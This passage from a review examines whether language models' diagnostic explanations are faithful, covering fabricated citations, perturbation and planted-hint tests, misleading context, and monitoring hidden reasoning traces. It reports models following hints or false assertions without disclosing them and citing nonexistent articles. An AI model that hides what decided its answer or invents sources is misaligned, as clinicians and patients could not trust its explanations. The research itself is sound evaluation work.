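Both models were poor at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66%, lower than the 74% it would have achieved by answering "no heart attack" every time. A specialised program did far better in the same study, but the study's affiliations include the company that makes the program. Newer models may read the traces better, but a clinician or software that measures the trace would still need to check their explanations against the image.

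### Checking links against the literature

The record can confirm that a patient has diabetes and kidney disease, but the claim that diabetes causes kidney disease needs support from research. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight models to assess 17 causal hypotheses about conditions common in diabetic patients. One was that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses supported and 6 unsupported. A model that accepted a hypothesis had to cite three articles, with links, abstracts and exact quotations.

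The eight models judged between 53% and 82% of the 17 hypotheses correctly. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 11 of them, or 65%, and five of the models got only 12 right. The models' main weakness was accepting false hypotheses, since none rejected more than half of them.

The evidence they cited was much worse. Adding up the published counts for all eight models gives these totals:

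| What the annotators checked | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that the models cited | 369 |
| Articles that exist | 103 |
| Existing articles that support the hypothesis | 67 |
| Links that lead to the right article | 55 |
| Exact quotations that support the hypothesis | 9 |

Fewer than one citation in five led to an article that supported the hypothesis. Mistral reached the right verdict on 12 hypotheses, but none of the 46 articles it cited exist. Gemini Pro had the most usable citations, but only 21 of the 48 articles it cited supported the hypothesis.

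These were older models, and several of them apparently answered from memory. Current systems rarely invent sources when they have documents to search. In CliniCARE-Bench, the systems could search a fixed collection of guidelines and policies, and 95% to 100% of their citations pointed to a real passage.

A real passage may still fail to support the claim it is cited for. The cited passage supported the claim in 81.4% of GPT-5.6-Luna's citations but only 62.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's, although the two systems answered almost the same share of questions correctly. On average, the systems also cited only 41% to 70% of the documents that governed a case. For a doctor, a missing guideline can matter as much as a false citation, because the guideline may contain an exception that applies to the patient.

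A program can easily confirm that an article exists and contains a given quotation, but deciding whether the article supports a causal claim takes more judgement. Ahmed and colleagues found seven real articles that reported only an association between two conditions. People with one condition may often have the other, but a third condition could be causing both.

### Knowing a causal rule and applying it

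A language model that checks causal claims has to detect this difference every time. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested whether six models could do so with short reports in the style of clinical trials. In one report, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine, an antibacterial drug. The models had to decide whether this showed that the drug speeds up healing. It doesn't, because the report includes no untreated wounds for comparison. One response identified the missing comparison, but another to the same question treated the 40% healing rate as evidence that the drug worked.

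The models did much better when they only had to judge a statement of the rule, for example that the result doesn't prove the drug effective because there is no comparison group. Five of the six were right at least 95% of the time. On the entailment questions, Jullien and colleagues report an average accuracy of 49%, although the twelve scores they list average 46%. They conclude that the models have learned the rule but can't apply it reliably.

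The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The direct statement already includes the objection that there is no comparison group, so the model only has to recognise that the objection is valid. The direct statement also has only two possible answers, while an entailment question has three. Each task had only ten examples.

The labels may have lowered the entailment scores as well. The template for the causal questions gives "contradiction" as the correct answer, but the paper's discussion gives "neutral" for the wound example. "Neutral" fits the paper's definition, since the drug may or may not have helped. If the scoring followed the template, it counted correct "neutral" answers as wrong.

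The labels can't show why a model's answers to the same question varied. On average, 84% of the responses to each causal question matched its most common answer.

The better results on direct questions suggest that more specific prompts could help verifiers check causal links. Suppose the 74-year-old's notes show that her legs began to swell a month after she started amlodipine. A verifier prompted only to check whether the notes support "amlodipine caused the swelling" may accept the order of events as proof. With a more specific prompt, it could check whether the notes establish the cause or only the sequence, and whether the swelling went down when she stopped taking the drug.

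## Testing whether the stated reasons decided the diagnosis

To find out whether the "Heart failure clinic" heading decided the 74-year-old's diagnosis, someone has to remove the heading and ask the model again. Searching her notes or UMLS would not reveal this.

### Changing one thing and asking again

A perturbation test compares two runs that differ in one detail. If the answer changes more often than it would between two identical runs, that detail influenced it. Researchers may delete a finding from the question, damage the chain, or add a hint and check whether the chain mentions it.

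Most current test designs go back to two papers from 2023. In one, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts. As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the chosen answer and never mentioned the pattern.

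The other paper, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested the chain itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. One question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The right answer is 7.2%. When an inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had clearly used the chain.

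The chain changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without a chain, the model answered 82% to 96% of the science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems. A chain therefore seems to matter most when the model can't reach the answer without it. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning a model writes after settling on an answer can still be faithful.

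### Deleting the reasons a model gives

Medical studies often delete findings from the question. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Each model chose an answer and named the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score for a question is:

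causal faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

The average score was 0.233, so removing a cited concept changed the answer less than a quarter of the time. It was lower when the original answer was correct (0.212) than when it was wrong (0.398).

The worked example is a newborn girl with a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question is what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, in which a piece of chromosome 22 is missing, and chose a low level of parathyroid hormone as the answer.

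| Concept the model cited | Answer after its removal | Counted as causal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal features present at birth | Unchanged | No |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of blocked intestine | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Yes |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But two of the five concepts aren't in the case as printed. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own conclusion, and low parathyroid function appears only in the option the model chose. Bolla and colleagues don't explain what they deleted for these two. If they deleted the option, the model had to choose another one, and if they deleted nothing, the change was random. Counting only the three concepts from the case, the score is 0.33.

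Random changes may affect the other scores too. In a separate test, the researchers asked the same questions ten times each. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in 73% of runs on average, so about 27% of its answers differed. Its causal faithfulness score was 0.28. If the deletion test used similar settings, most of that score could be noise. The problem is smaller for GPT-4o-mini, which gave the same answer in 92% of runs and scored 0.25. Deleting a phrase that the model had not cited would provide a proper comparison.

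Noise and uncertainty may also explain why wrong answers scored higher. An uncertain answer will change after almost any edit, including one that removes a relevant finding. Across all six models, less consistent answers tended to have higher scores (rank correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That is possible, but a model with strong evidence for the right answer would produce the same pattern.

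They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the cited concepts. This low overlap seems less alarming because even repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 14% of concepts. Much of the disagreement may come from how models word their concepts.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. The models had to support each step with an exact quotation from the question, and the researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker. Only 10% to 12% of these redactions changed the answer.

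They conclude that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, a sign that the stated reasons were unfaithful, but average accuracy fell for all three models. For ChatGPT-5, removing steps corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones. Because the model had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, it lost about 4.6 right answers and gained about 2.5, and its average accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

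### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure whenever a patient has at least four of five findings. If a patient has all five, deleting any one leaves four, so the diagnosis stays the same. The model would score zero on a test that deletes one finding at a time, even though it used every finding.

Sound medical reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose the odds of heart failure are 1 to 9 before any findings, and each of five independent findings triples them. With all five, the odds are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Deleting one finding lowers the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the probability falls to 50% only after three deletions. A doctor who followed Bayes's theorem exactly would therefore also score zero.

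Deleting findings in pairs would help. Under the four-of-five rule, deleting any of the ten pairs changes the diagnosis. If the chain also cites an irrelevant sixth finding, deleting it along with any one of the others does not change the diagnosis, which shows that the sixth finding played no part. Testing every combination of five findings takes 32 versions of the question, including the original. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their single deletions give only a lower bound on how much the reasons influence the diagnosis.

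A deletion may also fail to remove the information. The paper's own example describes a baby boy with silver hair and recurrent bacterial infections. The redaction marker replaces "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still reports several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections", so the model loses almost no information. Likewise, deleting the 74-year-old's heart attack from her notes but keeping her stent leaves a strong clue.

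Multiple-choice options make answers harder to change. If the alternatives to heart failure are gout, a broken ankle and appendicitis, heart failure remains the best choice after almost any deletion. In an open consultation, the same deletion might change the model's diagnosis to kidney disease or a side effect of amlodipine.

An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a reason, and it doesn't show that the model used the reason either. MedQA is public, so a model may have memorised the answer during training, and a memorised answer would also stay the same after deletions. The two studies do show that a single cited finding is seldom necessary for the answer. A doctor who discovers that one finding in a chain is wrong shouldn't assume that the model would have given a different diagnosis without it.

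### Edits that the chain doesn't mention

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined the chain and the answer together. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, with 13 kinds of edit to the question and 17 to the chain. Their main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate, uses edits that change the patient's age or sex, turn a finding into its absence, or reverse a word for severity, such as "mild" or "acute":

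Chain-Decoupling Rate = share of edits after which the chain doesn't mention the change and the answer stays the same

Llama-3.1-8B was asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops over years of living at high altitude. In its new chain, the model wrote that mountain sickness is also known as acute mountain sickness, discussed the acute illness and chose acetazolamide again.

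For the 11 models whose chains the researchers could read, 10,615 such edits had these results:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The Chain-Decoupling Rate, shown in bold, ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B, which wrote very short chains. A program checked for the new word in the chain, so it could have missed paraphrases. But when a language model instead judged whether the reasoning used the edit, the overall rate was almost the same, at 74.3%.

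Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither judged that the correct answer had clearly changed. Keeping the answer, which is half of this measure, was therefore usually right. Xu and colleagues recognise this, but argue that a faithful chain should still reflect the edit.

That depends on whether the detail mattered to the diagnosis. If a model never used the patient's sex, a chain that omits it describes the decision accurately, but the measure still counts it as decoupled. The mountain sickness chain has a clearer fault: it describes an illness that the question no longer concerns, so it is unfaithful to the record. A rate that counted only chains with outdated facts would be easier to interpret.

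Some of the edits also produce implausible patients. The program changes any age above 60 to 8, 14 or 17, so the 74-year-old could become an 8-year-old girl who had a heart attack four years ago. One clinician judged 27% of the edited questions medically invalid, while the other judged 6% invalid. A careful doctor would remark on such a patient, so a model that doesn't may be reading carelessly, but this is weak evidence about what decided its answer.

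When an edit changed the answer, the chain failed to mention the edit in about 85% of cases (16.6 of 19.5, right-hand column of the table). The edited detail probably influenced these answers, and a reader of the chain would not have known. Some of these chains may have reflected the edit without mentioning it, for example by no longer citing a fever that the edit had removed. Other changes may reflect instability in the model's answers, since adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, changed between 17% and 72% of answers, depending on the model.

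The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one of the harmful answers, a change to the patient's age or sex led a model to treat signs of possible sepsis as non-urgent.

### What damaging the chain shows

Xu and colleagues also edited the chains and let the models continue from there. Average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

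Accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, because newly correct answers offset new errors. Deleting a step changed 22% of Mistral-7B's answers and cutting the chain short changed 30%, yet its accuracy rose slightly under the chain edits. For Gemma-2-9B, the same edits changed 6% and 11% of answers.

Several of the edits were also mild. The accuracy figure averages five edits: cutting the chain in half, deleting a step, swapping two steps, inserting a harmless sentence and changing a number. The program picks which number to change at random, so it may only turn "Step 2" into "Step 4". None of the five inserts a medical error, such as the claim that natriuretic peptide makes the kidneys retain salt. Because the models still had the question and continued the reasoning, they could restore whatever was missing.

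The researchers also asked nine models to answer without a chain. This made almost no difference to the median model's accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 12 points lower with a chain than without one, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 points lower. Writing the chain must have affected many of these two models' answers, unless they mainly had trouble with the format.

### "Decorative" and unfaithful

Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it doesn't causally drive the final answer. They reserve the stronger term "unfaithful" for a chain that also misdescribes the process that did drive the answer. Their tests address only whether a chain is decorative.

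An explanation chain can be decorative, meaning that deleting it would not change the diagnosis, and still give the real reasons for that diagnosis. Suppose the 74-year-old's swelling, raised peptide and heart attack lead the model to diagnose heart failure, and it then writes a chain that cites them. That chain is decorative but faithful. If the clinic heading determined the diagnosis instead, the same chain would be both decorative and unfaithful. Damaging the chain has no effect in either case, so a perturbation test has to change the notes to tell the two apart.

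Barez and colleagues give a reason to expect such mismatches. A language model processes information along many paths at once, but a chain can describe only one sequence of steps. In research they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next. Similarly, a model could reach a diagnosis by recognising a familiar pattern in a patient's notes and then write out textbook physiology as the explanation.

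Expert doctors also recognise patterns and explain their diagnoses afterwards. Barez and colleagues reply that people can be questioned and their explanations checked against other evidence, while users often accept a model's chain without checking it. They recommend testing a chain before treating it as an explanation, but accept that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems.

That last point limits what the medical results can show. Models can answer many licensing questions immediately, like the school science questions of 2023. In the deletion tests by Bolla and colleagues, scores were higher on questions that most of the models got wrong, but there were only 23 of these, and uncertainty could again be the reason. Chains may influence the answer more in difficult, multi-step cases, which these studies did not test.

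### Measuring how far the answer shifts

A test that records only whether the answer changes when a detail of the case is changed will miss a fall in the answer's probability from 96% to 90%. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures the change in probability and compares it with how often the model mentions the detail.

Their method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as age or a symptom, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
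2. The tested model answers each version many times, which gives a probability for every option.
3. For each concept, the researchers calculate its effect on these probabilities and the share of explanations that cite it as a reason.
4. They correlate the two. A score near 1 means that the model cites what influences it.

The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the rewritten questions:

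effect = average of Σ p′(y) ln [p′(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is its probability after the change. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure 90% of the time and asthma 10%. If the question leaves out the swelling, the figures become 60% and 40%. The effect is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, even though heart failure is still the most likely answer.

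With invented figures for the 74-year-old, the method would detect the influence of the clinic heading:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Swollen legs | 0.05 | 90% |
| Raised peptide | 0.10 | 95% |
| Earlier heart attack | 0.05 | 80% |
| "Heart failure clinic" heading | 0.90 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.98, and the table also shows why. Showing the reason is the table's main advantage over a single score, because a hospital could then remove such headings before the model reads the notes.

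Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of trials. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never sex. The researchers also found that, on medical questions, explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

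The method handles overlapping evidence better because it counts small shifts. But if five findings matter equally and the model always cites all five, nothing varies and the correlation is undefined, even though the explanation is perfect. The results also depend on the second model, which has to change one concept without changing the others. If it removed a woman's heart attack but not her stent, the test would understate the heart attack's effect.

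In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to 20 MedQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17, Llama 3 70B 0.22 and Llama 3 8B 0.29, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 on questions about social stereotypes. They emphasise that the more accurate models had lower scores on the medical questions. But the 90% confidence intervals for all three medical scores include zero and overlap almost completely, so 20 questions can't establish that trend. The same is true of their finding that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes its explanations more faithful.

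### Planted hints

A planted hint avoids much of the redundancy problem, because researchers can concentrate on cases where the answer did change. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentions the hint |
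|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler acknowledgements. Claude followed wrong hints equally often whether or not it mentioned them, but when it did mention them, a reader could see where the answer came from.

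Subtler cues had little effect on these models. The researchers also repeated a version of the 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to all three worked examples was B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

Following a hint can be reasonable, since someone who writes "the correct answer is B" may well know. The fault is in presenting the answer as the product of medical reasoning. The prompt specified only two to four sentences, but a reason that changes most of the answers should be among the first to include.

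*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests whether such omissions occur because the chains have limited space. On general-knowledge questions, three small models omitted the hint at least 80% of the time when they followed it. The researchers then sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in hidden labels or formatting, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

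Some omissions may therefore be incomplete reporting, as the paper argues. This is little help to a doctor, who usually reads only one explanation and doesn't see another sample that would have mentioned the decisive influence.

The paper also finds that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that doesn't mention it. Such a chain helps to produce the answer but leaves out where its reasoning came from.

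### Misleading information in medical questions

Real records can contain wrong diagnoses that doctors have copied from note to note. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two ways such errors might mislead a model. They added either invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer or a bare assertion that that answer was correct. They used 8,627 questions and checked for disclosure on 1,153 of them.

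| Model | Followed false evidence | Followed a bare assertion | Response omits the evidence | Response omits the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is the newest model in any of these studies. It resisted false evidence much better than the smaller models, but still accepted an unsupported assertion about half the time. An assertion from an authority raised the share of answers that followed it by 71 percentage points, while one from the patient raised it by only 4. A "Heart failure clinic" heading resembles an assertion from an authority, which suggests it could strongly influence a diagnosis.

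Leaving out a cue means different things in the two conditions. When GPT-5.4 didn't mention the false evidence, only 2% of its answers were the wrong answer that the evidence supported. It had mostly ignored the evidence, so there was little to disclose. When it didn't mention an assertion, 61% of its answers were the asserted wrong answer. In about 53% of all assertion cases on the smaller set, GPT-5.4 gave the asserted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion.

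To find out how an unmentioned cue works, the researchers took 40 chains in which DeepSeek-R1 14B had followed a cue without mentioning it. They cut each chain at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency towards the wrong answer had to come from the chain. In the typical chain, the wrong answer became at least 50% likely about a third of the way through when the cue was false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was an assertion.

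In these cases, the chain passed on the error without identifying its source. This is some of the best evidence that medical chains can influence the diagnosis, but it comes from one fairly small model and from chains the researchers chose because the cue had worked.

### How convincing the answers are

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate, from 1 to 5, the models' answers to 30 patients' questions from an online forum.

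| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

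Laypeople found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, while physicians rated them the least accurate. Physicians saw clear differences in accuracy but almost none in logical consistency. Raters within each group agreed only moderately, with a reliability of about 0.5 for the averaged ratings.

The physicians' ratings, which the paper describes as measures of faithfulness, can't measure faithfulness to the decision because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, nobody can see that by reading an explanation. ChatGPT-5 had the best ratings from physicians, yet it never acknowledged a hint in the hint test. The two experiments used different questions, so they don't show that a hinted answer would have misled the physicians, but the ratings would not have revealed it if one had.

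### When users can't see the reasoning

Current models often write a long reasoning trace before they respond. The companies that sell the leading models withhold the full trace, and their products may show only a summary. A doctor who asks such a product for its reasons may therefore read an explanation that differs from the text the model used to work out the diagnosis.

A model's trace can mention the misleading cue far more often than its response does. gpt-oss-120b, whose trace is public, omitted the cue from only 2% to 6% of its traces but from 54% to 93% of its responses. A summary of the trace might include the cue or omit it, and Linzmayer and Elhadad did not test summaries.

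The researchers tested how well a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, could detect from a model's traces or responses that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of normal cases, it caught 78% of the misled answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces and 23% when it read the responses. The best result from any model's responses was 32%. The researchers had developed the monitor's instructions on the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases. Without those instructions, it caught 46% from the traces.

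Some of the tests are also impossible when the trace is hidden, because nobody outside the company can cut it short or insert a mistake. Editing a summary of the trace doesn't change the reasoning behind it. Xu and colleagues could not calculate the Chain-Decoupling Rate for their three commercial models because they had saved only the answers. Rule-based systems avoid this problem because their recorded steps determine the answer.

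For other systems, a hospital can still change the patient's notes and see whether the diagnosis changes. It could run the 74-year-old's case 25 times with the clinic heading and 25 times without it. If the share of heart failure diagnoses fell from 90% with the heading to 40% without it, the heading would be a major influence, regardless of the stated reasons. The test doesn't require access to the trace, but someone has to suspect the heading first.

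## Giving the model ontology paths before it explains

A developer can look up medical facts and put them in the prompt before the model writes its explanation, instead of checking the explanation afterward. The model can then base its explanation on facts with a known source, although it may not use them.

### From a progress note to a path

The system that Gao and colleagues built in 2025 has the name DR.KNOWS, short for Diagnostic Reasoning Knowledge Graph System. It reads a progress note, the entry that hospital staff write each day about a patient, and helps a language model list the patient's current diagnoses. It works in five steps:

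1. Two programs find the medical terms in the note and match them with UMLS concepts.
2. DR.KNOWS looks up each concept's direct neighbours in a graph of SNOMED CT concepts. The graph contains only the 107 relation types that the team's physician had kept as relevant to diagnosis.
3. A trained ranking model scores the neighbours by how well they fit the note, and DR.KNOWS keeps the best ones.
4. DR.KNOWS looks up the neighbours of those concepts and ranks again.
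5. The best paths go into the prompt with the note. The prompt tells the language model to imagine that it is a medical professional "equipped with a knowledge graph", and asks for diagnoses and reasoning.

In the paper's example, the note mentions fever, cough and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. DR.KNOWS keeps the neighbours that best fit the note and reaches "Pneumonia and influenza" and "Respiratory distress syndrome" in the second step. Both are reasonable suggestions, but the first is a category, so the model still has to choose a disease within it.

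DR.KNOWS writes each path as concepts and relation names joined by arrows. The arrows follow the order of the search, so a path from cough to pneumonia runs from effect to cause, and only the relation's name indicates which is the cause.

For the ranking, DR.KNOWS represents the note's text, the note's concepts and the candidate path as three lists of numbers, x, v and p. The more accurate of its two versions combines them as follows:

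α = Σ xₐ v_b p_c W_abc

The sum runs over every combination of one number from each list. Training set the weights W so that paths ending in a diagnosis from the patient's record would score higher than other paths. A high score therefore means that a path resembles those that led to recorded diagnoses in similar notes, but the path may not explain the patient's symptoms.

The system also uses only part of the note. Gao and colleagues left out the section with vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results because one of the language models could process only 512 tokens. The input would include the 74-year-old's raised peptide only if her doctor had mentioned it elsewhere in the note.

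### How far to search

The number of candidate concepts grows quickly with each step through UMLS. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, started from the concepts in biomedical research questions and reached thousands of others in two steps and more than a million in five. Developers usually remove some vocabularies or relations to keep the search manageable, but among the systems in this review that report their choices, no two made the same ones.

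Ranking after every step, as DR.KNOWS does, also limits the search. However, it may discard a concept that looks irrelevant but would have led to the right diagnosis one step later.

*LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster program that can follow every path for up to five steps. In the first round, the language model proposes diagnoses, and the program deletes any that it can't reach from the note's concepts within a set number of steps. In the second, the program lists other diseases within reach, and the model picks the relevant ones.

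One real patient had newly diagnosed diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The model proposed asthma, kidney stones, high blood sugar, lactic acidosis and hypovolaemia (too little fluid in the circulation). With a limit of one step, the program deleted kidney stones and hypovolaemia. It then gave the model eleven other diseases, and the model picked diabetes.

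The second round clearly improved this patient's list, but the deletions are harder to defend. The program removed hypovolaemia, which ketoacidosis often causes, only because the graph did not link it directly to the concepts in the note.

On the hospital notes, the two rounds brought mostly small gains in diagnostic accuracy. The gains were larger on DDXPlus, a set of simulated patients, and generally grew with the number of steps. Part of that growth may occur only because a looser limit deletes fewer correct diagnoses.

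### What the paths changed

DR.KNOWS is not very accurate by itself. Its best F-score for finding the recorded diagnoses was about 25 out of 100 on each of two sets of hospital notes. On the public set, which comes from intensive care, it found 37% of the diagnoses that lay within two steps of the note's concepts, and only 19% of the concepts it proposed were recorded diagnoses. Listing every concept in the note gave an F-score of 21.

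Gao and colleagues gave these paths to T5 and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would use the paths. In the table, the concept F-score measures whether the model named the right diagnoses, and ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of its answer matches the reference list.

| Model | Concept F-score, without paths | Concept F-score, with paths | ROUGE-L, without paths | ROUGE-L, with paths |
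|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on the task | 26.19 | 27.78 | 29.08 | 30.72 |
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 16.04 | 18.21 | 19.77 | 15.49 |
| ChatGPT, five examples in the prompt | 20.96 | 26.02 | 21.23 | 25.43 |

Without examples, the paths helped ChatGPT name the right diagnoses but moved its wording further from the reference. The formal names in SNOMED CT may have caused this change in wording, and the examples may have shown ChatGPT how doctors usually write such lists. The table gives the best result across several prompts, so some of the differences could come from the choice of prompt.

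These scores cover only the diagnoses. To assess the reasoning, two medical professionals rated ChatGPT's explanations for 92 notes, with and without paths. The number with a correct rationale rose from 46 (50%) without paths to 51 (55%) with them. Gao and colleagues report P < .001 for this comparison, but a net change of five notes can't produce a P value that low, so they probably tested the full ratings from 1 to 5.

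With the paths, the number of notes with omitted diagnoses rose from 9 (10%) to 15 (16%), which could be due to chance (P = .16). The share of outputs with any abstraction (content that goes beyond restating the note) fell from 88% to 78%. Gao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT needed less abstraction when it had the paths. It may also have repeated the paths instead of drawing its own conclusions, although the raters found its abstraction more effective with the paths.

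The error analysis found paths that gave ChatGPT no medical information. When DR.KNOWS finds no suitable diagnosis, it links a concept to itself, so one path led from "leukocytosis", a raised white cell count, back to "leukocytosis". Another led from "consulting with" to "consultation-action".

A more dangerous path came from a note stating that the patient had no known drug allergies. DR.KNOWS started from the concept "drug allergy", without the negation, and supplied a path to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine. If ChatGPT had repeated this path, its explanation would have been wrong about the patient despite citing a real UMLS link. For the same note, DR.KNOWS also supplied a path to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis, but ChatGPT left it out.

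### Citing statements by identifier

A model can reword a path so freely that a reader can't tell which links the explanation came from. Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed (2026), in *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, avoid this by giving every statement in their graph an identifier for the model to cite.

Their graph covers cardiovascular treatment and contains 257 statements. Each has a record that includes its sources, the strength of the evidence and the patients to whom it applies. For example, the statement that ACE inhibitors, a common type of drug, lower blood pressure has the identifier ASR_0033.

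The task is to choose a treatment, so the results don't directly measure diagnostic explanations. In one scenario, an adult has persistent high blood pressure, and the options are lisinopril (an ACE inhibitor), atenolol (a different type of drug) and giving up smoking. The expected answer is lisinopril, with a path of four statements:

ACE inhibitor → targets the enzyme ACE → takes part in renin–angiotensin activity → lowers blood pressure → lowers cardiovascular risk

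If the model cites statements by their identifiers, a program can confirm that each cited statement exists, that the prompt contained it and that it starts with the concept that ended the previous statement. The program can also check whether the cited source supports the statement. A doctor who doubts a step can open its record without searching the literature.

Scoring also becomes more exact. In the paper's worked example, a model recommends lisinopril and cites three of the four expected statements, so its precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/4. It also writes that lisinopril lowers LDL cholesterol, which nothing in the graph supports. This invented claim has no identifier, so it doesn't lower the precision. Mumtaz and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of unsupported claims, which is one in four in this example.

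A statement can have an identifier and still be false. Read one link at a time, the path above implies that renin–angiotensin activity lowers blood pressure. That activity raises blood pressure, and the drug works by reducing the activity. The word "targets" doesn't specify this reduction, and a reader who knows the drug will probably fill it in without noticing that it's missing. This error resembles the mistaken kidney rule, but the identifier at least shows which statement needs correcting.

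### Copying a path and using it

Mumtaz and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 80 scenarios generated from the graph. The model answered each scenario four times, each time with a different kind of material in the prompt, and 313 of the 320 answers received scores.

| Material in the prompt | Expected treatment chosen | F1 for the causal path | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 94.8% | Not defined | Not defined |
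| Associations, uses of the drugs and sources | 87.3% | 0.579 | 25.9% |
| Validated causal path | 80.8% | 0.808 | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 0.838 | 11.4% |

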